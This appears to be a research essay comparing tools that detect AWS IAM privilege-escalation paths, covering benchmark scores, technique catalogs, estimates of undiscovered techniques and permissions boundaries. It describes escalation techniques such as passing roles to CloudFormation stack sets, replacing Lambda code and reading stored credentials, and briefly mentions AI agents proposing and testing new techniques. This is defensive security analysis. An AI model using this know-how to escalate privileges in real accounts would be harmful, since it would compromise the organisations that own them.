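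Unit 42 ran this test to evaluate IAM-Deescalate, its program for removing escalation paths. The program uses PMapper to find principals that could become administrators, then adds policies that deny them the permissions they would need. It fixed all 24 cases that PMapper had found. When Unit 42 ran PMapper again, PMapper reported no escalation in any of the 31 cases, but seven still allowed it. Pacu and Cloudsplaining each detected five of the seven, and none of the three tools detected the other two.

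Cloudsplaining also kept reporting 14 of the cases that IAM-Deescalate had fixed, because it checks one policy at a time and so missed the new denials. Only five of its 19 warnings were correct.

Pacu correctly reported no risk for eight of the repaired cases, but it had also reported no risk before the repairs because it had no rule for those techniques. Unit 42 marked these results separately so that Pacu wouldn't get credit for recognizing repairs to problems it couldn't detect.

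### Datadog's list of 65

Art later moved to Datadog and started pathfinding.cloud, a public catalog of AWS escalation techniques. In December 2025, 27 of its 65 techniques (42%) were not detected by any open-source tool Datadog had evaluated. The catalog lists the tools that detect each technique and, where possible, links to the relevant lines of their code. According to haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), the project's documentation refers to PMapper, Cloudsplaining and Prowler for this comparison.

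The 42% applies to all the tools combined, so a company that uses only one would miss at least as many techniques, and probably more. Datadog attributes the gap to abandoned projects and to developers who don't know about the latest research.

In 2021, the four tools in Art's test together missed three of 31 techniques, or about 10%. Datadog used a longer list and a different set of tools, so the increase to 42% doesn't mean that the tools got worse. A tool that detected exactly Gietzen's 21 techniques would find the same paths in a real account whichever list it was tested on, but it would score 100% on the 2018 list, 68% on IAM Vulnerable and, counting each technique once, 32% on Datadog's list.

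The percentage also depends on how finely the list divides techniques. Datadog counts variants separately because a tool may detect some and miss others. Suppose a list covers two techniques, one of which has three variants, and a tool detects only the other. The tool misses half of the techniques, but three of the four entries if the list counts each variant separately.

The catalog may have grown since December. Art and Maher still gave the total as 65 in January (*Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*, 2026), but Art has since presented 17 new techniques found with the help of AI, according to Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026).

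In May, Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) introduced more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments. Datadog first built an environment for each technique in the catalog to confirm that the technique worked, then added others for longer chains, paths between accounts and other kinds of misconfiguration, so the total is not an updated count of techniques.

### A test by the winning tool's maintainer

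In April 2026 the maintainer of cloud-audit tested it and four other tools on 57 techniques. Of these, 32 came from IAM Vulnerable, which had gained a case since Unit 42's test, and 25 came from cloud-audit's own catalog.

| Tool | All 57 | 32 from IAM Vulnerable | 25 from cloud-audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cloud-audit 2.1.0 | 53 (93%) | 28 (88%) | 25 (100%) |
| Prowler 5.25.0 | 37 (65%) | 31 (97%) | 6 (24%) |
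| Cloudsplaining 0.8.2 | 20 (35%) | 20 (63%) | 0 |
| PMapper 1.1.5 | 19 (33%) | 14 (44%) | 5 (20%) |
| CloudFox 1.17.0 | 4 (7%) | 1 (3%) | 3 (12%) |

The overall ranking is not good evidence that cloud-audit is the best of these tools. It was built to detect the last 25 techniques, so its perfect score on them was expected. Prowler did better on the other 32. Cloud-audit's maintainer also has an interest in the result, and the tool's download page promotes its escalation checks with the claim that PMapper has been dead since 2022.

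The maintainer discloses the bias at the top of the article and gives separate results for the 32 cases. He or she also promises to test cloud-audit on Datadog's 65 techniques and to publish the results even if the tool does badly.

The four other tools together missed 15 of the 57 techniques, all from cloud-audit's catalog. The misses are still informative because these are documented techniques. They include passing a role to a Bedrock agent and replacing the role on an existing virtual machine.

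CloudFox scored low mostly because it is designed to list an account's resources and trust relationships for a penetration tester to examine, and doesn't match permissions against a list of escalation techniques. Prowler's score may not reflect everything it can do, because the maintainer credits its results to checks on individual policies, not to the graph feature that Prowler had added in version 5.17.0. The only IAM Vulnerable case Prowler missed was a chain of three role assumptions.

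### Why did PMapper score so much lower?

Unit 42 found that PMapper 1.1.5 detected 24 of 31 cases, while cloud-audit's maintainer recorded only 14 of 32 for the same version. The extra case explains only one of the 11 additional misses.

The rest of the difference comes from 12 cases. Unit 42 had marked 11 of them as found, but the maintainer marked them as missed. The reverse happened with the other one. The 11 are three ways to get another user's credentials, six ways to add permissions through a policy, replacing a Lambda function's code, and updating a CloudFormation stack. Art had already found that the older version 1.1.3 detected nine of these 11.

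The most likely explanation is that the maintainer scored the results by searching each tool's output for the names of resources and methods. PMapper describes paths in ordinary sentences, so this search could easily have missed some of its findings. The same method first gave CloudFox a score of 36, because it matched the name of every role CloudFox listed. The maintainer corrected that score to four and warned that the other tools' results might contain similar mistakes.

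The article also contradicts its own table in places. The text says PMapper detected role passing through the AWS services Glue and Data Pipeline, but the table marks both as missed, as did Art and Unit 42. The text also says Prowler's main checks cover about the same 22 patterns as Cloudsplaining's, but the table shows Prowler finding 11 more of the IAM Vulnerable cases.

None of this proves that scoring caused the difference, but the maintainer has published the test setup, so someone could repeat the test and read PMapper's output by hand. If Unit 42's result is right, PMapper's total would rise from 19 to about 29 of 57.

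Even so, PMapper would miss most techniques discovered recently. Its last release was in January 2022. It runs on Python 3.9 but needs code changes to work with 3.10 or later. People still cite it as the standard open-source tool for finding chains of role assumptions, which it does well.

A recently updated tool can still have an old list of escalation methods. Cloudsplaining had a new release in October 2025, but according to haitmg.pl, its developers last added substantially to its list around 2020.

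### A detector with no misses

*TAC* (2023) is more systematic. The researchers searched more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand for ways that permissions can pass from one entity, such as a role, to another. They grouped these into 219 templates, each covering a particular way for permissions to pass between two kinds of entity.

Let A₀(u) be the permissions that an untrusted principal u starts with, and let l be a permission it lacks. At each step i, the principal uses a permission pᵢ that it already has, which may give it new ones. TAC reports an escalation if it can find a sequence of n steps such that

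pᵢ ∈ Aᵢ₋₁(u) for every step i, and l ∈ Aₙ(u)

For example, the Deployer role can replace the code of the Billing function, which gives Deployer BillingAdmin's permissions. TAC adds these to Deployer's permissions and checks what else they make possible. It repeats this until it finds no new permissions. The process always ends because the number of permissions is finite and TAC never removes any.

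The study first appeared in April 2023, but the results below come from a version revised in 2026. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to generate 2,500 misconfigured AWS environments, checked each one by hand, and kept 500 for testing. They also used IAM Vulnerable and two real configurations from a cloud security startup. The table shows the share of escalations each tool missed.

| Test set | Cases | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
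| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated environments | 500 | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| IAM Vulnerable | 31 | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Real configurations | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TAC's perfect score doesn't show that the 219 templates cover every way to escalate privileges. The researchers had the language model base its environments on AWS documentation, IAM Vulnerable and earlier articles, including Gietzen's, so the test was unlikely to include a technique that nobody had documented. They also acknowledge that new AWS services may require new templates.

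The two real configurations are more like what a defender would face, because each contained a path of at least five steps. Pacu and Cloudsplaining don't follow chains, so their failure isn't surprising. PMapper does, and its failure suggests that a tool can do fairly well on single techniques and still miss a long path that combines several. Two configurations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

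Some of the study's claims about other tools conflict with earlier tests. It gives all the tools perfect precision, meaning that every path they report is real. But every test case contained a real escalation, so the test couldn't show whether a tool would raise a false alarm in a case without one. Unit 42 had found 14 false alarms from Cloudsplaining. The study also reports that PMapper entirely misses techniques that take over credentials or run code, although Unit 42 found that it detected several of both.

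PMapper's 29% on IAM Vulnerable equals nine missed cases, the number Art found with version 1.1.3. Unit 42 found seven with version 1.1.5.

TAC also has a version for customers who don't want to show an auditor their whole configuration. It asks the customer whether particular principals have particular permissions, and the customer can decline to answer. On the 500 generated environments, this version missed 57% of escalations when limited to ten questions and 27% when allowed 100. It found both escalations in the real configurations within 60 questions.

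### What counts as a miss?

Several disagreements between the tools are about which permissions deserve a warning. Cloud-audit reports the permission to attach policies to roles only if the principal can also assume a role. Its maintainer argues that the permission is otherwise useless, and attributes two of the tool's four misses to this choice.

The argument works for a user, who gains nothing from adding permissions to a role they can't assume. But a role with this permission over itself can attach an administrator policy to itself without assuming another role. Bishop Fox says every escalation case in IAM Vulnerable has both a user and a role, so cloud-audit's rule seems to hide a real path for the role.

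In cloud-audit's other two misses, the starting user was already an administrator. Cloud-audit skips administrators because they have nothing to gain from escalation. PMapper doesn't skip them, which is why it found one of the two cases. Skipping administrators wouldn't hide a path from an ordinary employee to an administrator, but these two cases still count as failures in cloud-audit's score.

Other permissions are dangerous only in certain accounts. Permission to replace Lambda code gives an attacker nothing if the account has no functions, or if none of them has a role with useful permissions. Even when a suitable function exists, something has to run it. A tool that reports the permission anyway produces a false positive, but the warning could become correct when a developer adds a function. Art found Pacu and Cloudsplaining useful for this reason, even though they report paths that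 don't currently work.

The lists also differ in what they include. Cloud-audit's 25 techniques include reading stored parameters and turning off multi-factor authentication. Turning off multi-factor authentication removes an obstacle but doesn't give the attacker any new permissions. As of December 2025, Datadog had not added techniques for reading credentials because Art wasn't sure they belonged in the catalog. Adding them would change every tool's detection percentage.

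### Common and rare techniques count the same

These scores give each technique equal weight, regardless of how often companies have the misconfiguration it requires or how often attackers use it, so a tool that misses ten rare techniques may leave a company safer than a tool that misses one common technique.

Two of the cases in the April test involve roles that trust too many outsiders. They match a flaw that AWS disclosed in December 2025, which let any AWS account assume one of the roles in a product called Harmonix on AWS EKS. CloudFox, which had the lowest score, found both cases. Cloudsplaining detected five times as many techniques overall but found neither case, so a company using Harmonix would have learned more from CloudFox.

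Cloud-audit's maintainer wanted to weight the techniques by how often they appear in real incidents, but says the data are hard to find. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts and found that 99% of cloud users, roles and service accounts had more permissions than they should. This suggests that misconfigurations are common, but doesn't show which techniques they make possible.

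A high score also doesn't guarantee that a tool will find a technique in a real account. The IAM Vulnerable cases average about two entities each, compared with 204 in the startup's configurations. In a larger account, a tool may have the right rule but make one of the policy-evaluation errors that Art found in 2021.

None of these tests included AWSHound. Its 36 traversable edge types can't be compared directly with Datadog's 65 techniques, because one edge type may cover several techniques and some edge types represent ordinary relations, such as an account containing a role. A company could measure AWSHound's coverage by installing Datadog's test environments in a separate AWS account and checking which of the known paths AWSHound finds.

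## Can missing edge types be found or counted before an attacker uses them?

A company can use Datadog's test environments to find out which documented techniques its tool misses, but the environments can't include techniques nobody has thought of. Researchers often find new techniques by changing part of a known one.

### Variations on known techniques

The 2018 list of AWS techniques includes passing a role to a new CloudFormation stack. CloudFormation then uses that role's permissions to create whatever the principal has asked for. CloudFormation stack sets deploy the same resources to several accounts or regions. A principal that can pass a role, create a stack set and create stack instances (the individual deployments) can escalate in much the same way. In December 2025 Datadog Security Labs reported that nobody had documented this version before.

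A rule for the original technique checks for both iam:PassRole and cloudformation:CreateStack. A principal with the stack-set permissions may have only iam:PassRole, in which case the rule doesn't match and the tool draws no edge. Art, who wrote the announcement, thinks some people already know about such variations because they are so similar to documented techniques.

In 2021, Art suggested looking at any service that accepts a role, and at any service where a principal could change an existing resource that already has a powerful role. The table sorts some documented techniques this way and shows when each appeared on a public list or in a published test.

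| Service | Give a role to something new | Change something that already has a role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lambda | Create a function (2018) | Replace a function's code (2018) |
| Glue | Create a development endpoint (2018) | Update an endpoint (2018) |
| CloudFormation | Create a stack (2018) | Update a stack (2021) |
| CodeBuild | Create a project (2021) | Update a project (by April 2026) |
| App Runner | Create a service (by December 2025) | Update a service (by December 2025) |

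In 2018, someone who noticed that Lambda and Glue had entries in both columns could have asked whether CloudFormation should too. CloudFormation did belong in both, but Art's test set did not include updating a stack until three years later.

This method works less well for techniques that differ from the known ones in an unexpected way. Like Shadow Credentials, BadSuccessor lets an attacker take over an account by changing attributes in the directory. A researcher starting from Shadow Credentials might have checked whether writing to each attribute of a user's account gives control of that user. That search would have missed the original BadSuccessor, because the attacker changed attributes of their own dMSA, not of the victim's account.

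### Suggestions from language models

Art has since used language models to speed up the search. In a talk on June 1, 2026, at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Art presented a workflow in which AI agents propose escalation techniques and automated tests check them in AWS. The tests are necessary because language models also suggest attacks that don't work. In the talk's abstract, Art calls the tests deterministic, meaning that a fixed procedure rather than a language model determines whether an attack worked.

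The abstract says the workflow found "over a dozen" new techniques. Conference Intel, which summarizes conference talks, gives a compatible figure of 17, but only the abstract's figure comes from Art, so it is safer to use. Even 13 new techniques would be equal to a fifth of the number in Datadog's catalog six months earlier.

Language models are useful here because there are far too many combinations to test them all, so a person or a model has to guess which few are worth testing. The paper on TAC, the detector with 219 templates, examined more than 14,000 AWS operations. These form about 98 million pairs and 457 billion groups of three. Groups of three matter because some attacks, such as the stack-set technique, need three permissions.

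The abstract doesn't report how many suggestions failed or which services the agents examined, so it's hard to tell whether the search was nearly exhaustive or had only begun.

People are also finding techniques in new services soon after AWS releases them. *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (Art, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust published several escalation techniques for Bedrock AgentCore in an article called "Mapping Every Privilege Escalation Path in AWS AgentCore". Searching one service is more likely to find every technique than searching all of AWS, but Garcia could still have missed one, and AWS could add a feature that creates another.

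Attackers can use AI in this way too. Art describes an experiment in which Unit 42 researchers let a group of AI agents attack a deliberately vulnerable Google Cloud environment. The agents' speed and creativity impressed the researchers, though the agents sometimes wasted time on dead ends. The experiment tested how well agents could attack one environment, not whether they could find techniques new to everyone. But for an attacker, an agent that tries a permission and gains a more powerful role has succeeded, even if the technique is already known or isn't in any catalog.

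Datadog's entries record who first documented each technique, but an attacker could have used it earlier without telling anyone, so it is difficult to know whether defenders found it first.

### What a test establishes

Datadog Security Labs built environments to check its catalog. Each one reproduces the misconfiguration in one entry and includes a script that carries out the full attack.

Suppose a test user starts with only the three stack-set permissions, in an account that has a suitable administrator role. If the user gains that role's permissions, the technique works under those conditions. It may still fail at a company whose organization-wide policies block one of the steps.

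The test also doesn't show that all three permissions are necessary. To show that, a researcher would have to remove each one in turn and check that the attack then fails. A rule that requires an unnecessary permission will miss real paths. For example, a principal that can pass a role and start a virtual machine can escalate without permission to list the account's roles. Listing them would help an attacker find a suitable role, but the attacker may already have the role's name from another compromised account. Datadog's entries therefore separate required permissions from those that are merely helpful.

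The entries also list two sets of prerequisites, one for becoming an administrator and one for gaining any new permissions. In the virtual machine technique, both require a role that trusts the service and is set up for use on virtual machines, but only the first requires that role to be an administrator. If a developer copied only the administrator version into a tool, the tool would miss a path to a role that can read customer data but can't administer the account.

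Failed tests are harder to interpret. The technique may not work, the script may contain a mistake, or the test account may lack something the attack needs. In AWS, permission changes can also take a moment to apply, so a script that doesn't wait long enough may fail even though the attack works.

A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. It shows that none of the candidates passed, but the models may never have proposed the right one. Better tests keep invented techniques out of the catalog, but they don't add any that the models missed.

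### From a catalog entry to a rule

A confirmed technique doesn't help a tool's users until someone adds it to the tool. Datadog publishes its catalog as a machine-readable file, and anyone can propose a new entry. Each technique and variant has its own identifier. For example, a security team can filter the file for techniques that PMapper misses and get a list of names rather than a percentage.

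Prowler uses this catalog to develop its graph feature. According to its developer guide, a new query can start from one of Datadog's identifiers or from a plain-language description. The guide provides patterns for four common types of escalation. A developer can therefore add a close variation, such as the one with stack sets, largely by changing which permissions an existing query looks for.

The guide's last step is to confirm that the query runs in the graph database. But a query with a misspelled permission could run and return nothing in every account. The developer can catch this by installing Datadog's test environment for the new technique, scanning it with Prowler and checking that the query finds the path. The environments with longer paths can also show whether a tool connects the steps. In one of them, a user must assume three roles in turn to reach a storage bucket, so a tool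 that lists only the last role as having access has missed the user and the first two roles.

Programs that share a catalog also have to agree on its labels. In Datadog's announcement, the sample entry for virtual machines has the category "new-passrole", while a sample search for similar Lambda techniques uses "service-passrole". A program that filtered for only one of these could miss techniques filed under the other without showing an error.

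A drawback of a shared catalog is that all the tools that take their rules from it will miss the same techniques. A company that gets empty results from three such tools has learned little more than it would have from one.

### Edges that users add themselves

Until 2025, adding an attack path to BloodHound usually required substantial work on the program itself. That July, SpecterOps released OpenGraph, which lets people outside the company add new node and edge types (SpecterOps, 2025). SpecterOps says researchers can begin with "little more than an idea and some basic scripting knowledge". The company also planned to use OpenGraph to expand BloodHound's built-in coverage faster.

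A researcher who discovers a technique can thus write a script that collects the necessary data and creates the edges, and others can use it without waiting for SpecterOps. This could shorten delays like those for the certificate techniques, but users who rely on the built-in edges may still wait. The edges for ESC14 arrived about a year after OpenGraph.

Researchers who use OpenGraph still have to understand the technique they are modeling. If they get one of its conditions wrong, they will add paths that don't work or miss some that do.

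Two companies with the same version of BloodHound may have different edge catalogs. Suppose one has added edges for its password manager and the other hasn't. Both search for a path from an ordinary employee to a domain administrator and find none. Only the first company's result rules out known paths through the password manager, and only if the added rules and data are correct. To interpret an old result, an analyst therefore needs to know both which version of BloodHound the company ran and which extensions it had installed.

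### Estimating how many are left

SpecterOps says the commercial edition of BloodHound keeps false positives in AWS "to near zero". A customer can check this by testing the paths BloodHound reports. A similar claim about missed paths would be much harder to check, because the customer would need some idea of how many techniques exist, including those nobody has found.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. One solution is capture–recapture. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 80 fish, and 20 of them are marked. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the original 100 are probably about a quarter of all the fish, so the lake has about 400.

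In general, if the first catch contains a fish, the second contains b, and m fish appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Two security tools can take the place of the two catches. Bishop Fox's 2021 comparison includes the necessary numbers, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. PMapper found 22 techniques, Pacu found 21, and 15 appear in both lists. The estimated total is therefore 22 × 21 / 15, or about 31.

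At first sight this is a remarkable success, because the test set contained exactly 31 techniques. PMapper and Pacu found 28 between them, so the formula implies that both missed about three, and Bishop Fox's table shows that they did miss three. But the same calculation gives different answers for other pairs of tools:

| Pair of tools | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated total |
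| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMapper and Cloudsplaining | 22 | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| PMapper and Pacu | 22 | 21 | 15 | 31 |
| PMapper and AWSPX | 22 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Cloudsplaining and AWSPX | 19 | 14 | 11 | 24 |
| Pacu and AWSPX | 21 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Pacu and Cloudsplaining | 21 | 19 | 19 | 21 |

The last pair gives the most misleading estimate. Pacu found everything that Cloudsplaining did, so the formula estimates a total of 21, the same number Pacu found. Someone with only these two results would conclude that no techniques were left to discover, although the test set contained ten more.

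The reason is that both tools drew on the same research. Pacu comes from Rhino Security Labs, the company behind the 2018 list, and Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings* credits that company's research for its explanations of the techniques. Capture–recapture assumes that appearing in one catch doesn't make a fish more likely to appear in the other. If two people fish in the same small bay, they will underestimate how many fish live in the lake because they keep catching the same ones.

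### Why one estimate matched the test set

PMapper and Pacu weren't independent either. The estimate came out right because of how Art had put the test set together.

Pacu detected all 21 techniques from 2018 and none of the ten that Art added. PMapper detected 15 of the 21, or 71%, and seven of the ten, or 70%. The formula in effect assumes that PMapper found 71% of all techniques, so dividing its 22 detections by 0.71 gives a total of about 31. This estimate matches the 31 techniques in the two groups because PMapper's detection rate was nearly the same in both.

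But most of those additions came from PMapper's source code. Suppose Art had instead added ten techniques that neither tool could detect. PMapper would have found 15 techniques, all of which Pacu also found, and the estimate would have been 15 × 21 / 15 = 21, even though the test set would still have contained 31.

The comparison also counted only techniques in the test set, and Art noted that the tools probably detected others. The estimate therefore depends partly on which techniques the tester already knew to look for. If PMapper had detected five techniques outside the set and Pacu none, counting them would have raised the estimate to 27 × 21 / 15, or about 38.

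By December 2025, Datadog had documented 65 techniques, more than twice the estimate. Some of the additional techniques could have been found in 2021. For example, AWS already had stack sets, but nobody had published the variation that uses them. Others use services that didn't exist yet, so the estimate couldn't have included them. One of these passes a role to AgentCore, which AWS introduced years after the comparison.

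Datadog also counts some variants separately, which raises its total. So the estimate of 31 was too low, but the 34 additional entries aren't an exact count of the techniques still undiscovered in 2021.

### Could a better count work?

A more useful version of this experiment would have two teams search the same AWS services during the same month, without sharing results or starting from the same public list. They would test every suggestion and agree beforehand on when two variants count as one technique. Most importantly, they would count every technique they confirmed, including those missing from existing catalogs.

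Independence would be hard to achieve. Most researchers in this field have read the 2018 list, and language models have probably learned from many of the same articles. While Art was preparing Datadog's catalog, Daniel Grzelak was working on a similar project, and the two gave each other feedback. A large overlap between their catalogs would therefore be weak evidence that few techniques remain to be found.

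Some techniques are also harder to find than others. Both teams would probably notice that a new service accepts a role, but both might miss an obscure interaction between two services. The easy techniques would make the overlap large, so the estimate would again tend to be too low. I would treat even a careful estimate as a rough minimum.

TAC's researchers instead read through AWS's operations, which at least shows how much of the system they examined. An AI-driven search could keep a similar record, listing every operation considered, every combination tested and why each test failed. The record would still not reveal a technique that the researchers or models had misunderstood, but it would show others what has not been examined.

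It might also help to track how quickly new techniques appear. The number of publicly listed techniques roughly tripled between 2018 and the end of 2025, and Art's workflow found over a dozen more by June 2026, so discoveries don't seem to be running out. But the totals also depend on how many people are searching, how they count variants and how many services AWS has added. A search that kept the services and the method fixed could show whether discoveries were slowing down. If they stopped, the method might have found all it could, and a different method might still find more.

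## Can an analysis err toward reporting too much instead?

The tools covered so far draw an edge only when someone has written a rule for it. An analysis could instead treat every permission as a possible step toward control unless someone has shown it to be harmless. An undiscovered technique would then already have an edge, so a search that found no path would be much stronger evidence that none exists. But many of the reported paths would not work.

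### An upper bound

Let H be a list of harmless permissions. A cautious search draws an edge for every permission that is not on H, and U_H(s) is everything it can reach from a principal s. A search with an ordinary catalog gives a lower bound on the principal's real reachable authority, A(s), so if the edges in that catalog are correct,

R_C(s) ⊆ A(s) ⊆ U_H(s)

The principal can reach everything in R_C(s) and nothing outside U_H(s). Whether it can reach the nodes in between is unknown.

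The upper bound holds only if the collector has read every permission and every other relation that can give control, such as a login session. The list of harmless permissions, H, must also be right. For example, AWSHound combines the permissions to create roles, attach policies and assume roles into one edge. SpecterOps notes that none of the three makes anyone an administrator by itself, but that they still aren't harmless. H is therefore safe only if no combination of permissions on it gives control. A combination that includes an unlisted permission is already covered, because that permission has its own edge.

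The analyst also has to decide where each edge leads. An unstudied permission may give control over more than the object it applies to. BadSuccessor, for example, turned Desktop Support's permission to create objects in one organizational unit into control of every account in the domain. The safe choice for an unstudied permission is to draw the edge to the whole domain or AWS account.

### One role with ten permissions

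Suppose an AWS role called ReportBuilder prepares monthly sales reports and has ten permissions. Two match known escalation techniques, and five only let it read information. The other three are write permissions in Almanac, an imaginary scheduling service so new that nobody has studied it. The table shows how many edges each approach draws.

| What the permissions allow | Ordinary catalog | Cautious, assuming all reads are harmless | Cautious, after checking each read |
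| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a Lambda function's code; send commands to a virtual machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Create, change or start a schedule in Almanac | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Read files in S3; read stored parameters; read the output of past commands | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| List the files in an S3 bucket; look up the bucket's region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total edges | 2 | 5 | 8 |

If the company removes the two permissions that match known techniques, a search with the ordinary catalog will find no paths from ReportBuilder, but the cautious search will still show three edges from the Almanac permissions to the whole account. If Almanac runs customers' code under a role, as many AWS services do, at least one of these edges may reveal a real path before anyone has published the technique. If Almanac only sends calendar reminders, all three are probably false positives.

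### Reads that expose credentials

If one of the stored parameters is an administrator's password, reading it is enough to take over that administrator's account. An analysis that assumes reads are harmless would ignore half of ReportBuilder's permissions and miss this attack.

AWS's access levels don't separate safe reads from dangerous ones. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines Read as permission to see a resource's contents and attributes without editing them. Looking up a bucket's region and opening a file in the bucket both count as Read, although the file might contain passwords.

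Some tools warn about such permissions. Cloudsplaining lists several read-only actions, including two for accessing secrets, under *Data Exfiltration*, a separate category from privilege escalation. In the April 2026 test published by haitmg.pl, cloud-audit was the only one of five tools to report permission to read stored parameters as an escalation path.

SpecterOps' *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021) describes how the company's testers escalated their privileges in a real AWS account using permissions from ReadOnlyAccess, a policy that AWS maintains. The policy let them read stored parameters, where AWS recommends keeping application secrets, and the output of commands run on virtual machines, which can include a newly set administrator password. Encrypting parameters with a key other than the default helps protect them, because the policy alone is then not enough to decrypt them.

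The article also shows how a harmless list can go out of date. In its example, an imaginary company gives its developers ReadOnlyAccess but denies them all IAM actions so that they can't look up who has access to what. In February 2020, AWS added a permission to the policy that lets its holders get the same information through another service, AWS Config. The company's restriction stopped working without anyone there changing anything.

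ReadOnlyAccess was at version 78 when that article appeared. According to AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*, it had reached version 185 by May 2026, so AWS had revised it about every 16 days. The policy still lets its holders read stored parameters and S3 files, but not the values in Secrets Manager. Anyone who listed the whole policy as harmless would have to review it again after every revision.

*TAC* probably comes closest to a complete list of this kind. It excludes the AWS operations that it found could not help permissions pass from one entity to another. But its category for taking over credentials covers creating or resetting them, not reading a stored password.

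TAC also ignores a new AWS operation until someone reviews it and adds it to a template. A cautious tool could instead treat each new operation as dangerous until someone reviews it.

### How AWSHound handles unknowns

AWSHound errs toward reporting too much when a policy depends on conditions it can't check in advance, such as the network address of a future request. It treats these conditions as unknown instead of true or false. Its developers decided to "keep the allows we cannot disprove and drop the denies we cannot confirm" (SpecterOps).

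If the Deployer role may replace the Billing function's code only from the office network, AWSHound still draws the edge and records the condition on it, because an attacker might be on that network. If another policy denies the action to anyone who hasn't used multi-factor authentication, AWSHound ignores the denial, because the attacker might have taken over a session that used it. Both choices can produce false positives without hiding real paths.

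When AWSHound can't read the policy on an encryption key, it errs toward reporting too little and draws no edge. This doesn't affect path searches, which don't follow encryption edges, but an analyst who looks up who can decrypt with that key may get an incomplete list.

This caution doesn't extend to unknown techniques. A condition can be unknown only when AWSHound is checking whether to draw a particular edge, such as the one from Deployer to Billing. AWSHound has no rule for Almanac, so it never checks whether ReportBuilder's Almanac permissions could lead anywhere, and it draws no edge even if it has confirmed that the role has those permissions.

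### Limiting what a principal can do

A company can also limit a principal's permissions directly with a permissions boundary. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, the principal can then use only the permissions that both its own policies and the boundary allow.

SpecterOps gives the example of a role called ci-deploy-role, which deploys Lambda functions:

| Action | The role's own policy | Boundary | Can the role do it? |
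| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create a Lambda function | Allows it | Allows it | Yes |
| Replace a function's code | Allows it | Allows it | Yes |
| Pass a role to a service | Allows it | Omits it | No |
| Create log groups and write log entries | Omits it | Allows it | No |

Without the boundary, ci-deploy-role could pass a powerful role to a new function. The boundary prevents this because it doesn't allow passing roles, even though no policy explicitly denies it. AWSHound takes the boundary into account and doesn't draw the edge.

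The boundary allows only four actions, so it blocks thousands of others, including any that nobody has studied. It would have blocked the CloudFormation stack-set technique years before anyone documented it. ReportBuilder also could not use Almanac unless someone added that service to its boundary.

A denylist blocks only the actions it names, so one built from a catalog of known techniques has the same gaps as the catalog. For example, a company using the 2018 list of AWS techniques might have stopped a role from creating CloudFormation stacks but still let it create stack sets and pass roles to them. Unit 42's repair program likewise left some escalation paths open because it relied on PMapper's findings.

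Software can help check what an allowlist permits. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes Zelkova, which translates policies into logical formulas and checks whether they meet a given requirement. A newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, does this for several kinds of policy together, including permissions boundaries. Such tools could show that a role can't use any action outside its allowlist, but they couldn't show that the allowed actions are safe.

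### What a boundary leaves open

The boundary on ci-deploy-role still allows it to replace an existing function's code and so gain that function's role. The same SpecterOps article describes this as one of the shortest routes in AWS from deploying code to gaining another role. AWSHound has a rule for it, but an allowed action could also be part of a technique that no tool covers.

In one of AWS's examples, a user named Shirley has a permissions boundary that allows every action in S3, CloudWatch and EC2. AWS says she can never perform operations in any other service. But Aqua Security found that services such as Glue and SageMaker keep files in S3 buckets, and that someone with full access to S3 can tamper with those services by changing the files. Shirley may therefore be able to affect Glue without any Glue permissions.

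Boundaries also have exceptions. AWS's security blog says that a role can't exceed its boundary even if another policy attached to the role grants more. But within one account, a policy attached to a resource can give a user access that the user's boundary merely omits. In AWS's example, a user whose boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager can still read a secret if the secret's policy names that user.

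For roles, Dahan (2022) explains in *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* that the outcome depends on whom the resource's policy names. If it names the role, the boundary must also allow the action, but if it names one particular session of the role, or everyone, the boundary need not allow it. An explicit denial in the boundary always applies, so a company can avoid these exceptions by denying everything outside the allowlist.

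A boundary also limits only what a principal does under its own identity. AWS gives the example of Zhang, who creates accounts for new employees. His boundary blocks his own access to S3, but he can create a user who has it. AWS acknowledges that the administrator who delegates this job to him is in effect trusting him with S3.

Zhang's boundary also lets him reset the password of any user except that administrator. If the company later creates another user with administrator permissions and forgets to add it to the exception, Zhang can take over that account.

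An allowlist therefore limits reachable authority only if its actions don't let the principal take over or create a more powerful one. Checking this is easier for four actions than for the thousands AWS offers, if the list names each action. An entry such as "s3:*" also covers any actions AWS adds to S3 later.

### Would anyone be able to use the results?

The main objection to over-reporting is that it would produce too many false positives. Suppose each of a company's 200 principals has at least one unstudied write permission. A cautious search would report all 200 as possible administrators, which wouldn't help the company decide what to fix first. People might soon stop reading the reports, including those about real paths.

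These false positives would also be harder to dismiss than ordinary ones, because a warning about an Almanac permission doesn't describe an attack that an engineer could test. The engineer would have to show that no attack is possible, and a few failed attempts wouldn't prove that.

Developers therefore have good reasons to prefer precision. For someone with hundreds of accounts to fix, a short list of working paths is more useful than a complete list of possible ones. SpecterOps advertises "real, accurate edges" in its commercial AWS product, and TAC reports a path only when it can give every step.

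But a company could apply the cautious rule to only a few principals, either those that would do the most damage if an attacker controlled them or those that attackers are most likely to reach. If all of a role's permissions are harmless and nothing else gives it control of another principal, the search from that role ends immediately. The company needs complete data on that role, including any resource policies that apply to it, but not on every other principal in the account.

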